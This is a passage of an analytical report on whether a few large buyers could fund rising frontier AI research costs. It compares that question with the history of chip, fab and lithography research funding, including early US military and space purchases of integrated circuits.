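# How a few large buyers paid for rising chip and lithography research costs, and what that suggests about funding frontier AI

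## What is being compared, and what would the comparison have to show?

Frontier AI research is the work of producing the next generation of the most capable AI models. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of it, and each generation has tended to cost more than the last. The frontier research cost is what a developer spends on computing time, data, staff and failed experiments to reach that next generation. It excludes the cost of running current models for customers. People disagree about who can keep paying for frontier research, and the answer affects how fast AI can advance.

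Chipmakers have faced a similar problem for sixty years. New generations of chips have needed more expensive research and factories, and at several points a few companies or governments paid a large part of the cost. A few buyers might be able to do the same for AI, even while most of the economy adopts it slowly. Whether the history of chips supports that conclusion depends on the exact claim about AI and on whose money the chip buyers were spending.

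### The argument, premise by premise

The case that slow adoption will hold back AI research runs like this:

1. The cost of frontier AI research keeps rising.
2. Developers must cover it from revenue, or from investors who expect revenue later.
3. Enough revenue requires wide adoption, meaning that people and firms across much of the economy use AI and pay for it.
4. Wide adoption is slow.
5. So AI research can go no faster than adoption allows.

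The reply is that premise 3 is false, because a few buyers who value the product very highly can pay for the research by themselves, even if everyone else is slow to buy it.

The argument and the reply are both reconstructed from parts that different people hold, mostly for their own purposes. The closest published version of the argument is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. It estimates that the computing for a frontier training run, the long calculation that produces a model, costs about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It adds that many enterprises are struggling to adopt AI, and that companies may sharply cut their spending on scale if revenue doesn't appear. These claims cover premises 1, 2 and 4. The report's conclusion is milder than line 5, because it says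 progress would then depend more on better algorithms and need not stop.

*Up the Stack* (2026), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the policy researcher Akash Kapur, also supports Premise 2. Narayanan and Kapur write that AI companies are on an "upgrade treadmill", in which they spend more than their revenue on training and take on ever larger investments to do it. The premise fits Google least well, because Google can draw on profits from advertising.

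The argument depends mainly on premise 3, and its most direct defender is Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball objects to US government limits on who may use the newest models. He argues that companies are building data centres for a global market, and that nobody spends $100 billion on one to serve "whatever 100 companies" the government lets in. His claim is about what investors assume, and it concerns data centres that serve customers as well as researchers, so it does not show that 100 companies could never pay for the research alone.

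The economist Andrew Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion a year by the tenth year to justify their share prices. The amount depends on the return investors demand and on how much of each dollar of sales is left over as cash. If the whole world spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services, the two companies would need between 15% and 56% of it. Peterson also observes that heavy business use grows slowly, because it depends on customers rebuilding their workflows around the models. But these are the revenues needed to satisfy shareholders. A company could disappoint its shareholders badly and still afford its next model, so the figures support premise 3 only to the extent that disappointed investors stop paying.

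### What Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and what they leave open

Premise 4 comes mainly from Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor (no relation to Kapur), whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits and harms come when people use it. A long series of steps separates the laboratory from that use. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the steps with language models (a new method), then an AI code editor (a product), then individuals making simple apps with it (early adoption), and finally extremely personalised software (adaptation). Each step takes time, and the later ones involve changing habits, organisations and laws.

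Narayanan and Kapoor include ChatGPT usage in their evidence. In September 2025, they reported in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users turned to one on any given day. Use then rose dramatically when OpenAI made the software choose the model automatically. The episode can support either side, because people were slow to change until one product decision quickly changed their behavior.

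None of this is about revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects "not because capabilities will hit a wall"; they think the effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. Refuting premise 3 would not refute their main thesis.

In Cotra and Narayanan's published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan argues that the speed of AI development itself is limited by learning rather than money, because AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations. Spending by rich customers could not remove that limit alone.

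The same conversation contains the closest thing to a direct exchange on premise 3. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worries that AI companies will focus their systems on speeding up AI research, "make enough money to keep going", and not bother with good products for everyone else. Narayanan agrees that some executives have this strategy, but thinks it is unlikely to work because of the need to learn from deployment. He also thinks the companies have had to put much more effort into products than they had hoped. Neither says how much money is enough, or how many customers it would take.

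Other critics focus on adoption. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, the group's members expect progress to accelerate rapidly at around that point. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the ones who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. This is a claim about who uses AI and to what effect, which makes it different from the few-buyers reply it resembles. The one large sale the paper mentions is $800 million of US Defense Department contracts, spread over four companies, which is less than the low end of the projected cost of a single next-generation training run. An AI company earns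 nothing from using its own models, though it may get more research for its money, which would be an objection to premise 1.

One reply to premise 4 is that sufficiently capable AI systems would remove the obstacles to their own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this view. If it is right, revenue would come quickly from many customers, and nobody would need the few rich buyers.

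The writer Nathan Lambert comes closest to making this reply. According to Narayanan and Kapur's summary, he predicts two tiers of customers. Those at the frontier of knowledge work will pay large premiums for products that use the best models, and everyone else will make do with models that anyone can download. His forecast, as summarised, includes no calculation showing that the extra money would cover the research costs.

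Narayanan and Kapur give a reason to doubt that it would. They expect competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. A customer may value a product highly and still pay little for it if three companies sell near-identical versions and switching is easy. The reply therefore holds only if buyers value frontier AI highly and also have some reason to pay accordingly.

### Arguing from past cases

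A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to help predict its outcome. A city planning a tram line can collect the final costs of thirty earlier lines, start by assuming the usual overrun, and then adjust for whatever is unusual about its own plan. The method works only if the planners choose the cases for their similarity and include the ones that went badly.

Narayanan and Kapur compare six industries that had to build expensive infrastructure: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. The builders ended up with thin profits in all of them except cloud computing and chip manufacturing. Narayanan and Kapur attribute the chip exception to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that has a near-monopoly in the most advanced chips. Anyone who reasons about AI from chips alone is therefore starting from an unusual case.

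Even a fair count of past cases can mislead if it leaves out why they turned out as they did. Narayanan and Kapoor report that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns in railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those cases predict little about AI unless regulators treat it the same way. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for jumping from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and an argument from chips to AI is open to the same criticism.

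This report compares frontier AI funding with three cases from the chip industry. In the early 1960s, US military and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components in one piece of silicon. In 2012, three chipmakers bought shares in ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and helped pay for its research. Today, only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced chip factories, and orders from a few very large customers and public subsidies help them do it.

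### How a chip is made

A chip starts as a design that specifies where its transistors (tiny electrical switches, now often billions of them) and wiring will go. Many designers, including Nvidia and Apple, don't own a chip factory (called a fab). They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC is the largest foundry.

The fab begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon with room for many copies of the chip. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer and prints a pattern on it with light, a step called lithography. Chemicals and gases then remove or add material according to the pattern, and the fab repeats the cycle for each layer. Finer patterns generally require light of a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and only ASML sells the machines.

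A node is one generation of this whole manufacturing process, and the leading-edge node is the most advanced at a given time. Names such as "3 nanometres" no longer give the size of any particular part of the chip.

### Five ways a buyer can pay for research

A customer's money can reach a supplier's laboratory by several routes, and they differ in who takes the loss when the research fails.

| Way of paying | What the buyer pays for | Who loses if the research fails |
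|---|---|---|
| High purchase price | Early or scarce products, at well above the cost of making them | The supplier; the buyer already has the products |
| Research contract | The research work itself | Mostly the buyer, unless payment depends on results |
| Share purchase | Part-ownership of the supplier | The buyer, along with the other shareholders |
| Prepayment | Products that the supplier will deliver later | The buyer, if the supplier can neither deliver nor refund |
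| Ordinary profit margin | Existing products at the usual price, which includes some profit | The supplier's owners, whose profit paid for the research |

With a high purchase price, unlike an ordinary margin, the buyer pays an unusual premium to have something new, often before anyone else wants it. With an ordinary margin, only the supplier decides to fund research, and millions of customers can pay for it without knowing.

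### Few customers or few uses

"A few buyers paid for it" can describe two quite different situations. Suppose a company that makes a special glass needs $100 million to develop the next version, and its only two customers, both phone makers, agree to pay $50 million each. Together they sell 100 million phones a year, so the research adds one dollar to the price of a phone, and the money ultimately comes from 100 million people. If phone sales fell to 5 million, the same research would cost $20 a phone, and the two customers might well refuse to fund it.

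If the glassmaker instead sold to 400 observatories, all for use in telescopes, it would have many customers but its glass would have only one use. The world's astronomy budget would still limit how far its income could grow.

The phone makers order the glass only because other people want phones, so their orders are an example of derived demand. Premise 3 is about this final demand from the people who use the product, which can't be determined from the supplier's number of direct customers. Ball's 100 companies are a small number of customers, but if they were banks, hospital chains and software firms that used AI to serve hundreds of millions of people, their payments would still depend indirectly on wide adoption.

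### What the chip cases would need to share with AI

The inference from chips to AI holds only if costs in the two fields grow at comparable rates. A bill that rises by 15% a year doubles in five years, and a group of rich buyers may well be able to pay it. A bill that triples every year is 243 times as large after five years, and few buyers could keep paying it for long. These rates are illustrative, but success in funding the slower growth would be little evidence that buyers could fund the faster growth.

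AI buyers would also have to commit about as firmly as ASML's customers, who put money down years before the machines were ready for mass production. AI buyers can often leave at short notice. Peterson cites a report that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract.

Last, final demand would have to be similarly broad or narrow in both cases. If the few buyers of chip technology were passing on money from hundreds of millions of people who bought phones and computers, the example supports premise 3, because wide adoption funded the research all along. Only a case in which few buyers also served few uses, and still kept up with rising costs, would count against the premise.

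## How fast have the costs of chip research and chip factories risen?

Developing and making advanced chips has been getting more expensive for more than fifty years. The growth rate depends on what one counts, but most estimates fall between 7% and 18% a year. Costs double in about ten years at 7% and in about four years at 18%.

### The research behind Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next decade. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years. This forecast, known as Moore's law, described the industry well for decades, though no law of physics required it to. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) suggests that through the 1980s the forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because chipmakers kept to the timetable, believing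 their competitors would too.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers from spending. As Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain in an earlier version of the paper, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then divided each year's total by the average income of men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired if all of it had gone on pay. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000. Its research effort is 1,000 researchers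 both times.

The 18-fold rise took place over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. If research effort grew at a steady yearly rate *g*, then

(1 + *g*)^43 = 18, so *g* ≈ 0.07, or 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues report 6.8%, mainly because they use continuous compounding.

Research spending in dollars grew faster than this, because dividing by pay removes inflation and the general rise in salaries, which the companies also had to pay for. If graduate pay rose by, say, 4% a year, dollar spending rose by about 11% a year, or nearly a hundredfold over the whole period. The dollar rate is the fairer comparison with AI costs, which people usually quote without any adjustment.

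The estimate also depends on which research is counted, because many of these firms did a lot of work that had little to do with packing transistors more tightly. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the rise shrank to a factor of 8, or about 5% a year. A broader count gave a factor of 26, or about 8% a year. For Intel alone the factor was 347, but in 1971 Intel was three years old and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a large company.

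If the early data leave out firms that were doing research in 1971, the total for that year is too low and the estimated rise since then is too large. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to limit it by including firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild.

Most published objections are about what the increase means. According to Clancy, some critics think research should count as equally productive if it keeps delivering the same absolute gain, even when the percentage gain shrinks. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, applies this to chips, arguing that it is hardly surprising that doubling their density takes more work now, because they are millions of times denser than in 1970 and each doubling adds millions of times as many transistors as one did then. Kressel, in *The end of Moore’s Law?*, accepts that transistors are getting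 harder to shrink but thinks fears of stagnating computing power are premature. Clancy reports that Kressel points to other improvements, such as energy efficiency, that a count of transistors misses.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the newest challenge, tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. It found that patents per unit of research input have increased, while firms' average growth after accounting for their patents has declined. But patents are a loose measure of ideas, and the result covers the whole economy, so it can't settle what happened in chips.

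These objections matter a good deal to economists who want to know whether science is slowing down, but less to the question of who pays. To get the next doubling on time, the chip industry had to buy far more research than before, whether or not ideas were running out. Kressel's point still applies, because some of the money bought lower power consumption and other benefits, so not all of it should be counted as the cost of increasing density. That is a reason to take the factor of 8 seriously as a lower estimate.

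### Rock's law and the price of a fab

Rock's law is a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an investor on Intel's board, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore’s Law and Rock’s Law* (2025).

In *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper on the US government and microelectronics, Slomovic (1988) put the cost of a first-rate fab for mass-produced memory chips at about $200 million. If that cost had followed the rule and doubled every four years, a fab would cost about $145 billion in 2026, far more than any single fab actually costs.

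The actual cost of a fab is harder to determine, because fabs differ in size and companies often announce the price of a whole site. TechNode's *TSMC to expand 2nm capacity to 10 fabs* (2025) gives an estimate of $9.3 billion for each of three new fabs in Taiwan. TSMC's planned project in Texas would cost $22.6 billion (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*), and WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) treats it as a single new plant. TSMC has also committed another $100 billion to Arizona for at least four 2-nanometre fabs as well as packaging plants (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*), so those fabs can't cost more than $25 billion each on average.

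| Source | Fab and date of the figure | Cost | Yearly growth since 1988 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slomovic | Memory fab, 1988 | $0.2 billion | – | – |
| TechNode | One 2-nanometre fab in Taiwan, 2025 | $9.3 billion | 10.9% | 6.7 years |
| Downing | Texas project, 2026 | $22.6 billion | 13.2% | 5.6 years |
| James | Average Arizona fab, 2026 | At most $25 billion | At most 13.5% | At least 5.5 years |

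These figures are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices have risen by a little under 3% a year since 1988, so the increase after inflation is between about 8% and 11% a year. The Texas rate is also slightly too high, because TSMC would not start production there until 2031. Counting to that year lowers it to 11.6%.

Rock's law fits better if the data end in 2015. A commonly quoted price of $14 billion for a fab that year implies growth of 17% a year up to then, close to a doubling every four years. The new Taiwanese fabs cost less than that a decade later, which probably has more to do with the size of the plants than with any fall in building costs. The range of 11% to 13% is rough because there are so few data points, each for a different kind of fab.

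Even at that slower rate, fabs have come to take up a larger share of chipmakers' revenue. In the early 1980s, chipmakers typically spent 15% to 20% of revenue on capital investment, according to a figure Slomovic cites. TSMC typically spends 30% to 50%, according to Conversable Economist. Part of the difference is that TSMC only manufactures, while most of the older companies also designed and sold their own chips.

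### The price of printing

Tools and equipment make up $14 billion of the $22.6 billion Texas budget, and lithography machines are among the most expensive of them. *The price of independence*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution, puts the price of one machine at around $200 million. Slomovic's entire memory fab cost that much in 1988, not adjusted for inflation. ASML's older deep-ultraviolet immersion machines sell for less than half as much. Its newest EUV machines, the High-NA models, print finer patterns and cost more than $350 million each.

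ASML's research spending has grown faster than the cost of a fab. It rose from about €590 million in 2012 to about €4.3 billion in 2024, or 18% a year in nominal euros. Some of the increase came from buying Cymer, which makes light sources for ASML's machines, in 2013. ASML could afford the increase because its sales grew almost as quickly, by 16% a year, from €4.7 billion to €28.3 billion. Research therefore rose only from 12% of sales to 15%.

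### How transistors got cheaper anyway

Meanwhile, customers paid less and less for each transistor. Hutcheson (2003), in *Moore's Law*, calculates that the average price fell about 33% a year, from 56,480 billionths of a dollar in 1988 to 204 billionths in 2002.

Flamm explains how this can happen with a simple identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per unit area of silicon × area of the chip) ÷ transistors on the chip

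In his basic example, a new node arrives every three years and halves the area each transistor needs. The next chip has four times as many transistors, so it takes up twice the area. If processing a given area costs the same as before, the chip costs twice as much to make, and the cost per transistor halves in three years, a fall of 21% a year.

Memory chips did better because their designers found ways to stack parts of each memory cell vertically, so the chips grew by a factor of only about 1.4 per generation. The calculation becomes 1.4 ÷ 4, which works out to a fall of about 30% a year and matches the record of memory prices from 1974 to 1995.

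Processing costs per square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. Flamm leaves this increase out of his calculation because manufacturers were also wasting less silicon on defective chips, and he thinks the savings roughly offset it.

Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law 101*, recalls Moore's view that the industry would keep growing as long as each doubling of transistors cut the cost per transistor by at least 30%. By that rule, a given area of silicon could cost up to 40% more with each node, since it would hold twice as many transistors at 70% of the old cost each (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). At one node every two years, that allows an increase of about 18% a year. The price of a whole fab could rise faster if the fab also processed more silicon.

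Higher volume also lowered prices, because manufacturers got better at making a chip as they made more of them, a pattern called the learning curve. For one type of memory chip, Slomovic shows the price per bit falling to 68% of its previous level each time total production doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price to about 2% of its starting level. The saving therefore depended on selling enormous numbers of chips, more than a small group of users could have bought unless they were buying for many others.

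It is less clear that transistors will keep getting cheaper. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) reports that a wafer at the next node, 1.4 nanometres, is expected to cost up to $45,000. At that price, TSMC would have to fit over 50% more transistors on each wafer than at 2 nanometres for its customers to pay less per transistor.

### Why so few companies are left

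More than twenty companies made chips at the leading-edge node around 2000. Today there are three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Rising costs leave room for fewer companies mainly because research and fabs are fixed costs, which a company has to pay however little it sells. The number of wafers it must sell to break even is the fixed cost divided by the margin on each wafer, which is the price minus the cost of materials, labour and power. For example, if a new node costs $10 billion and the margin is $5,000, each company needs to sell 2 million wafers. If customers want 10 million wafers over the life of the node, five companies can survive. If the next node costs $20 billion and nothing else changes, each company needs to sell 4 million, and only two can survive.

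TSMC plans three new fabs in Taiwan that will cost $28 billion and together produce more than 100,000 wafers a month, or about 6 million over five years. Over that period, the fabs will cost about $4,700 per wafer, and each wafer sells for $30,000. A rival that built the same fabs but used only a seventh of their capacity would need to recover about $33,000 per wafer, more than the selling price, before paying for any research, materials or staff. It could build a smaller fab, but developing the manufacturing process would still cost it nearly as much as it costs TSMC.

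Fixed costs drive producers out only if those costs grow faster than the market, or more exactly, faster than the total margin it provides. On Hutcheson's figures, worldwide chip revenue grew by 19% a year from 1971 to 1988, about as fast as fab costs rise under Rock's law, so the market could support more expensive fabs without losing producers. From 1988 to 2000 revenue grew by only 11% a year, even though 2000 was the peak of a boom. Two years later revenue was almost a third lower, and companies that had planned their next fab around the boom had far fewer sales to spread its cost over.

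Companies dropped out over the following nodes, usually by giving up on the newest chips while continuing to make older ones. Taiwan's UMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries both did so in 2018, before reaching 7 nanometres.

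## How did military and space programmes pay for the first integrated circuits?

When integrated circuits went on sale in 1961, they had almost no commercial buyers. They were slow, replaced only a handful of ordinary parts each, and cost many times as much as those parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, a short history of the first orders. For the next few years, the US Air Force, NASA and their contractors accounted for nearly all sales. These were anchor buyers, customers whose early or large orders make a supplier's investment worthwhile before other customers exist.

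### Two computers that had to fly

In 1962 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a guidance computer for Apollo, NASA's programme to land people on the Moon. Each computer used about 4,000 integrated circuits, all of one simple type. The programme bought about 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, for a total of $4 million to $6 million. These purchases made Apollo the largest user of integrated circuits until 1965. Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian company, was an early supplier.

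The Air Force's order was for Minuteman II, a long-range nuclear missile. Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation, built the guidance system. Texas Instruments won a contract in 1962 to design 22 custom circuits for it, and Westinghouse and Clevite developed others. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo in purchases of integrated circuits. *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (Electronics World, November 1965) put Autonetics' purchases for the missile at $16 million so far that year, which was more than a quarter of the government's spending on integrated circuits in 1965.

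The Air Force accepted the price of integrated circuits because it wanted Minuteman to fly further without carrying less or becoming less reliable. According to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a 1965 account by Air Force Systems Command, which managed the work, the Air Force could either develop a new propulsion system or make the electronics smaller and lighter. A $20 circuit was cheap compared with a new rocket engine, even if ordinary transistors could do the same job for much less. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out in 1964 that some missions needed a ton of fuel for every pound they carried.

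Noyce thought reliability mattered even more than weight. Military electronics had become so complicated that something was usually broken. The B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War. Many failures happened at the soldered joints between parts, and an integrated circuit eliminated most of those joints.

A demonstration computer that Texas Instruments built for the Air Force in 1961 shows how much this could help. Its 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts. Suppose every part, of either kind, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a mission, and a single failure stops the computer. The chance that the computer survives is then

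- with separate parts: 0.9999^8,500 ≈ 43%
- with integrated circuits: 0.9999^587 ≈ 94%

The failure rate is made up, but the early reliability records were good. By 1964 the circuits in Apollo's computer had run for a combined 19 million hours with two failures, one of which happened when someone moved the machine. Noyce judged that equipment with integrated circuits was already ten times as reliable as the older kind.

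A handful of contractors placed the large orders, and the circuits had only a few uses, in missiles, spacecraft and other government equipment. The money came from taxes, so it didn't depend on companies or households adopting the new technology. Of the three chip industry cases, this one comes closest to fitting the claim that a few rich customers could pay for AI research by themselves.

### What the government bought

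Slomovic's RAND paper reproduces the standard figures for the period, which cover all US shipments of integrated circuits. The economist John Tilton estimated government purchases for 1962 to 1964 and total shipments for 1962. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Other purchases ($ million) |
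|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 (estimate) | 4 (estimate) | 100% (estimate) | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 (estimate) | 94% (estimate) | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 (estimate) | 85% (estimate) | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Government purchases of integrated circuits rose every year and were almost 29 times as large in 1968 as in 1962. The government's share of the market fell because other customers' purchases grew much faster, from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968.

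The military and space share of early sales is uncertain. For 1964, Tilton estimated 85%, while Noyce expected more than 95%. Electronics World surveyed manufacturers and put the military share at only 65%. The magazine may have averaged the companies' percentages without weighting them by size, so a small firm such as Stewart-Warner, which sold 90% of its output to industry, would have pulled the average down. It may also have left out NASA. If 65% is right, though, commercial buyers spent about $14 million in 1964, more than twice what the table implies, and needed less government help than most histories suggest.

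Even people in the business didn't foresee how quickly the commercial market would grow. Noyce had better information than almost anyone and a strong interest in finding commercial customers, yet in 1964 he forecast that military and space equipment might still take as much as 55% of integrated circuits in 1970. The government's share was already below that in 1966, and by 1968 it was 37%.

Over the seven years, the government spent about $402 million, or roughly $4 billion in today's money. This spending launched the chip industry, and it was small because the industry was small. The same amount would cover one next-generation AI training run at the lower or middle part of the cost range that the *International AI Safety Report* projects.

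### How experience lowered the price

No consistent record of yearly prices seems to exist, but dividing the value of shipments by the number of circuits gives a rough average price. Air Force Systems Command reported that manufacturers made about 2 million circuits in 1964, four times as many as in 1963. It expected them to make 8 million in 1965 and 27 million in 1966.

| Year | Circuits shipped | Average price | Total shipped since the start of 1963 |
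|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 0.5 million | $32 | 0.5 million |
| 1964 | 2 million | $20 | 2.5 million |
| 1965 | 8 million (forecast) | $10 | 10.5 million |
| 1966 | 27 million (forecast) | $5.50 | 37.5 million |

Prices fell very quickly even from the lower starting point in Electronics World, which reported an average of $20 in 1963 and projected a fall to $1 by 1970.

Much of the fall came from the learning curve. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fraction *s*, then

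cost now = starting cost × (1 − *s*)^*d*

where *d* is the number of doublings since the start. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, cites Tilton's finding that *s* was between 20% and 30% for early semiconductors.

Total production rose from 0.5 million at the end of 1963 to 37.5 million at the end of 1966, a factor of 75. That is 6.2 doublings, because 2^6.2 ≈ 75. Starting from $32, the formula gives

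- at 20% per doubling: $32 × 0.8^6.2 ≈ $8
- at 30% per doubling: $32 × 0.7^6.2 ≈ $3.50

The average price of $5.50 lies between the two and implies that the price fell about 25% with each doubling. The calculation leaves out the few circuits made before 1963 and uses the Air Force's forecasts for the last two years. Using only the counts for 1963 and 1964 gives a slower fall of about 17% per doubling.

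Practice made such a difference because most of the early circuits didn't work. Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, explains the arithmetic that worried the industry. If 90% of the transistors on a wafer are good, only 12% of 20-transistor circuits will work (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If 97% are good, 54% of the circuits will work, so the manufacturer gets more than four times as many circuits to sell from the same wafer at almost the same cost. Finding what spoiled the transistors took a lot of trial and error on a running production line, and large orders paid to run it.

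The 25% is probably too high as a measure of learning alone, because prices also fell for other reasons. Fairchild began moving work to Hong Kong in 1963, where wages were lower. Competition also increased. By 1964 Texas Instruments and Fairchild had half the market between them, Motorola and Westinghouse had nearly 20%, and about twenty other companies shared the rest. The mix of products changed too, because commercial customers didn't need the extra testing that the military paid for. The trade magazine Electronics (May 1964) reported that Fairchild's cheap industrial circuits matched its military ones except for the range of temperatures they could stand.

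Fairchild also cut its prices deliberately, so they reflected the sales it hoped for as well as what it had learned. Berlin writes that Noyce and his colleague Gordon Moore had expected commercial customers to arrive sooner than they did. The company eventually felt it had to sell an integrated circuit for less than the separate parts. By late 1965 it was selling one with four transistors and six resistors for 99 cents. Electronics World calculated that the separate parts would cost $1.50, or about $6 once wired and packaged.

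### Orders did more than research contracts

In the same 1964 article, Noyce said that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of spending on research and development. Taken literally, that is about $50 for every government dollar.

That ratio is too high. The $2 million was probably the Air Force's first contract with Westinghouse, which began in 1959 with about that much in emergency funds. The Air Force soon gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design and make circuits, and $2.1 million more in December 1960 to work out how to produce them in quantity. These three contracts alone bring the ratio down to about nineteen to one. Noyce also gave no breakdown of the $100 million, and companies would have spent some of it without any government contracts.

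Still, if companies had spent $100 million on research by 1964, as he estimates, sales of integrated circuits can't have paid for all of it. Manufacturers shipped only $61 million of them from 1962 to 1964, which wouldn't have been enough even if the circuits had cost nothing to make. But from 1959 to 1963 US manufacturers sold about $2.7 billion of semiconductors, mostly transistors and other single components, and $100 million is less than 4% of that. The government bought about 41% of these semiconductors as well. Profits on older products, which had a much broader set of customers, therefore probably paid for much of the early research, and the prospect of military orders made the spending look worthwhile.

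Mowery compares the prospect of those orders to a prize. Texas Instruments spent its own money to develop something that met military requirements, knowing that a large contract might follow. Jack Kilby built the first working integrated circuit there in 1958 without government funding. The following year, Noyce developed a version at Fairchild that was much easier to manufacture.

The armed services paid for research into miniature electronics throughout the 1950s, but they backed approaches other than the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million, mainly at RCA, on a scheme to stack tiny modules. The Navy preferred circuits made from thin films. The Air Force wanted "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would perform a whole function without containing recognisable transistors or resistors. A 1977 MIT study that Slomovic quotes found that "substantially none" of the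 major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

Research contracts also tended to go to the wrong companies. In 1959 new firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales. Most of the research money went to established makers of vacuum tubes, the glass components that transistors replaced. Fairchild's managers disliked direct government work, and such work made up only about 5% of the effort in the company's laboratory in 1962. Langlois reports in *Computers and Semiconductors* that almost all scholars agree government purchasing helped the industry far more than research support did.

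Orders helped suppliers in several ways:

- **Price premiums.** In the middle and late 1950s, the military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did. Some of the difference paid for tougher products and more testing, but the prospect of high prices still gave companies a reason to enter the market early.
- **Progress payments.** The government paid in instalments as the work advanced, so a supplier didn't have to finance the whole job until delivery. A small company could take on an order that would otherwise have used up its cash.
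- **Second-sourcing.** The government wanted at least two companies to be able to make each important part. The original supplier had to share its design and know-how with a competitor, which spread the technology. Suppliers often welcomed this, because customers were more willing to use a new company's part if a larger company could also supply it.
- **User feedback.** Military customers reported faults in detail and had strong views on how to avoid them. One Autonetics contract made Fairchild document its manufacturing processes and build special production lines for high reliability.

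Second-sourcing differs from the others because it made it harder for a supplier to keep its prices high. The government was paying for both a technology and a group of competing suppliers. That served its own interests, but it also let later commercial customers choose between several manufacturers.

Research contracts may have helped more than the MIT finding suggests, because that finding is about inventions. A good part of the government's money went into production engineering, which rarely leads to a famous patent. In 1956 the Army committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve companies. The government paid for the engineering, and the companies paid for the equipment and factory space. Contracts could also prompt competitors to spend their own money. Air Force Systems Command quotes the engineer A. P. Stern, who wrote in 1964 that companies without a large contract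 entered the field at their own expense so as not to be left behind. This fits Noyce's estimate, though the Air Force was not a neutral judge of its own programme.

Orders didn't guarantee success either. Westinghouse had the first big research contract and was a supplier for the Minuteman missile, yet it never made a profit on integrated circuits and stopped making them in 1969, according to the trade magazine Elektronik (1970).

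### Would commercial buyers have come anyway?

Most historians think the government's orders made a large difference. Mowery argues that these orders let companies move down the learning curve fast enough to create a commercial market. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* goes further and calls government support essential to getting the market started.

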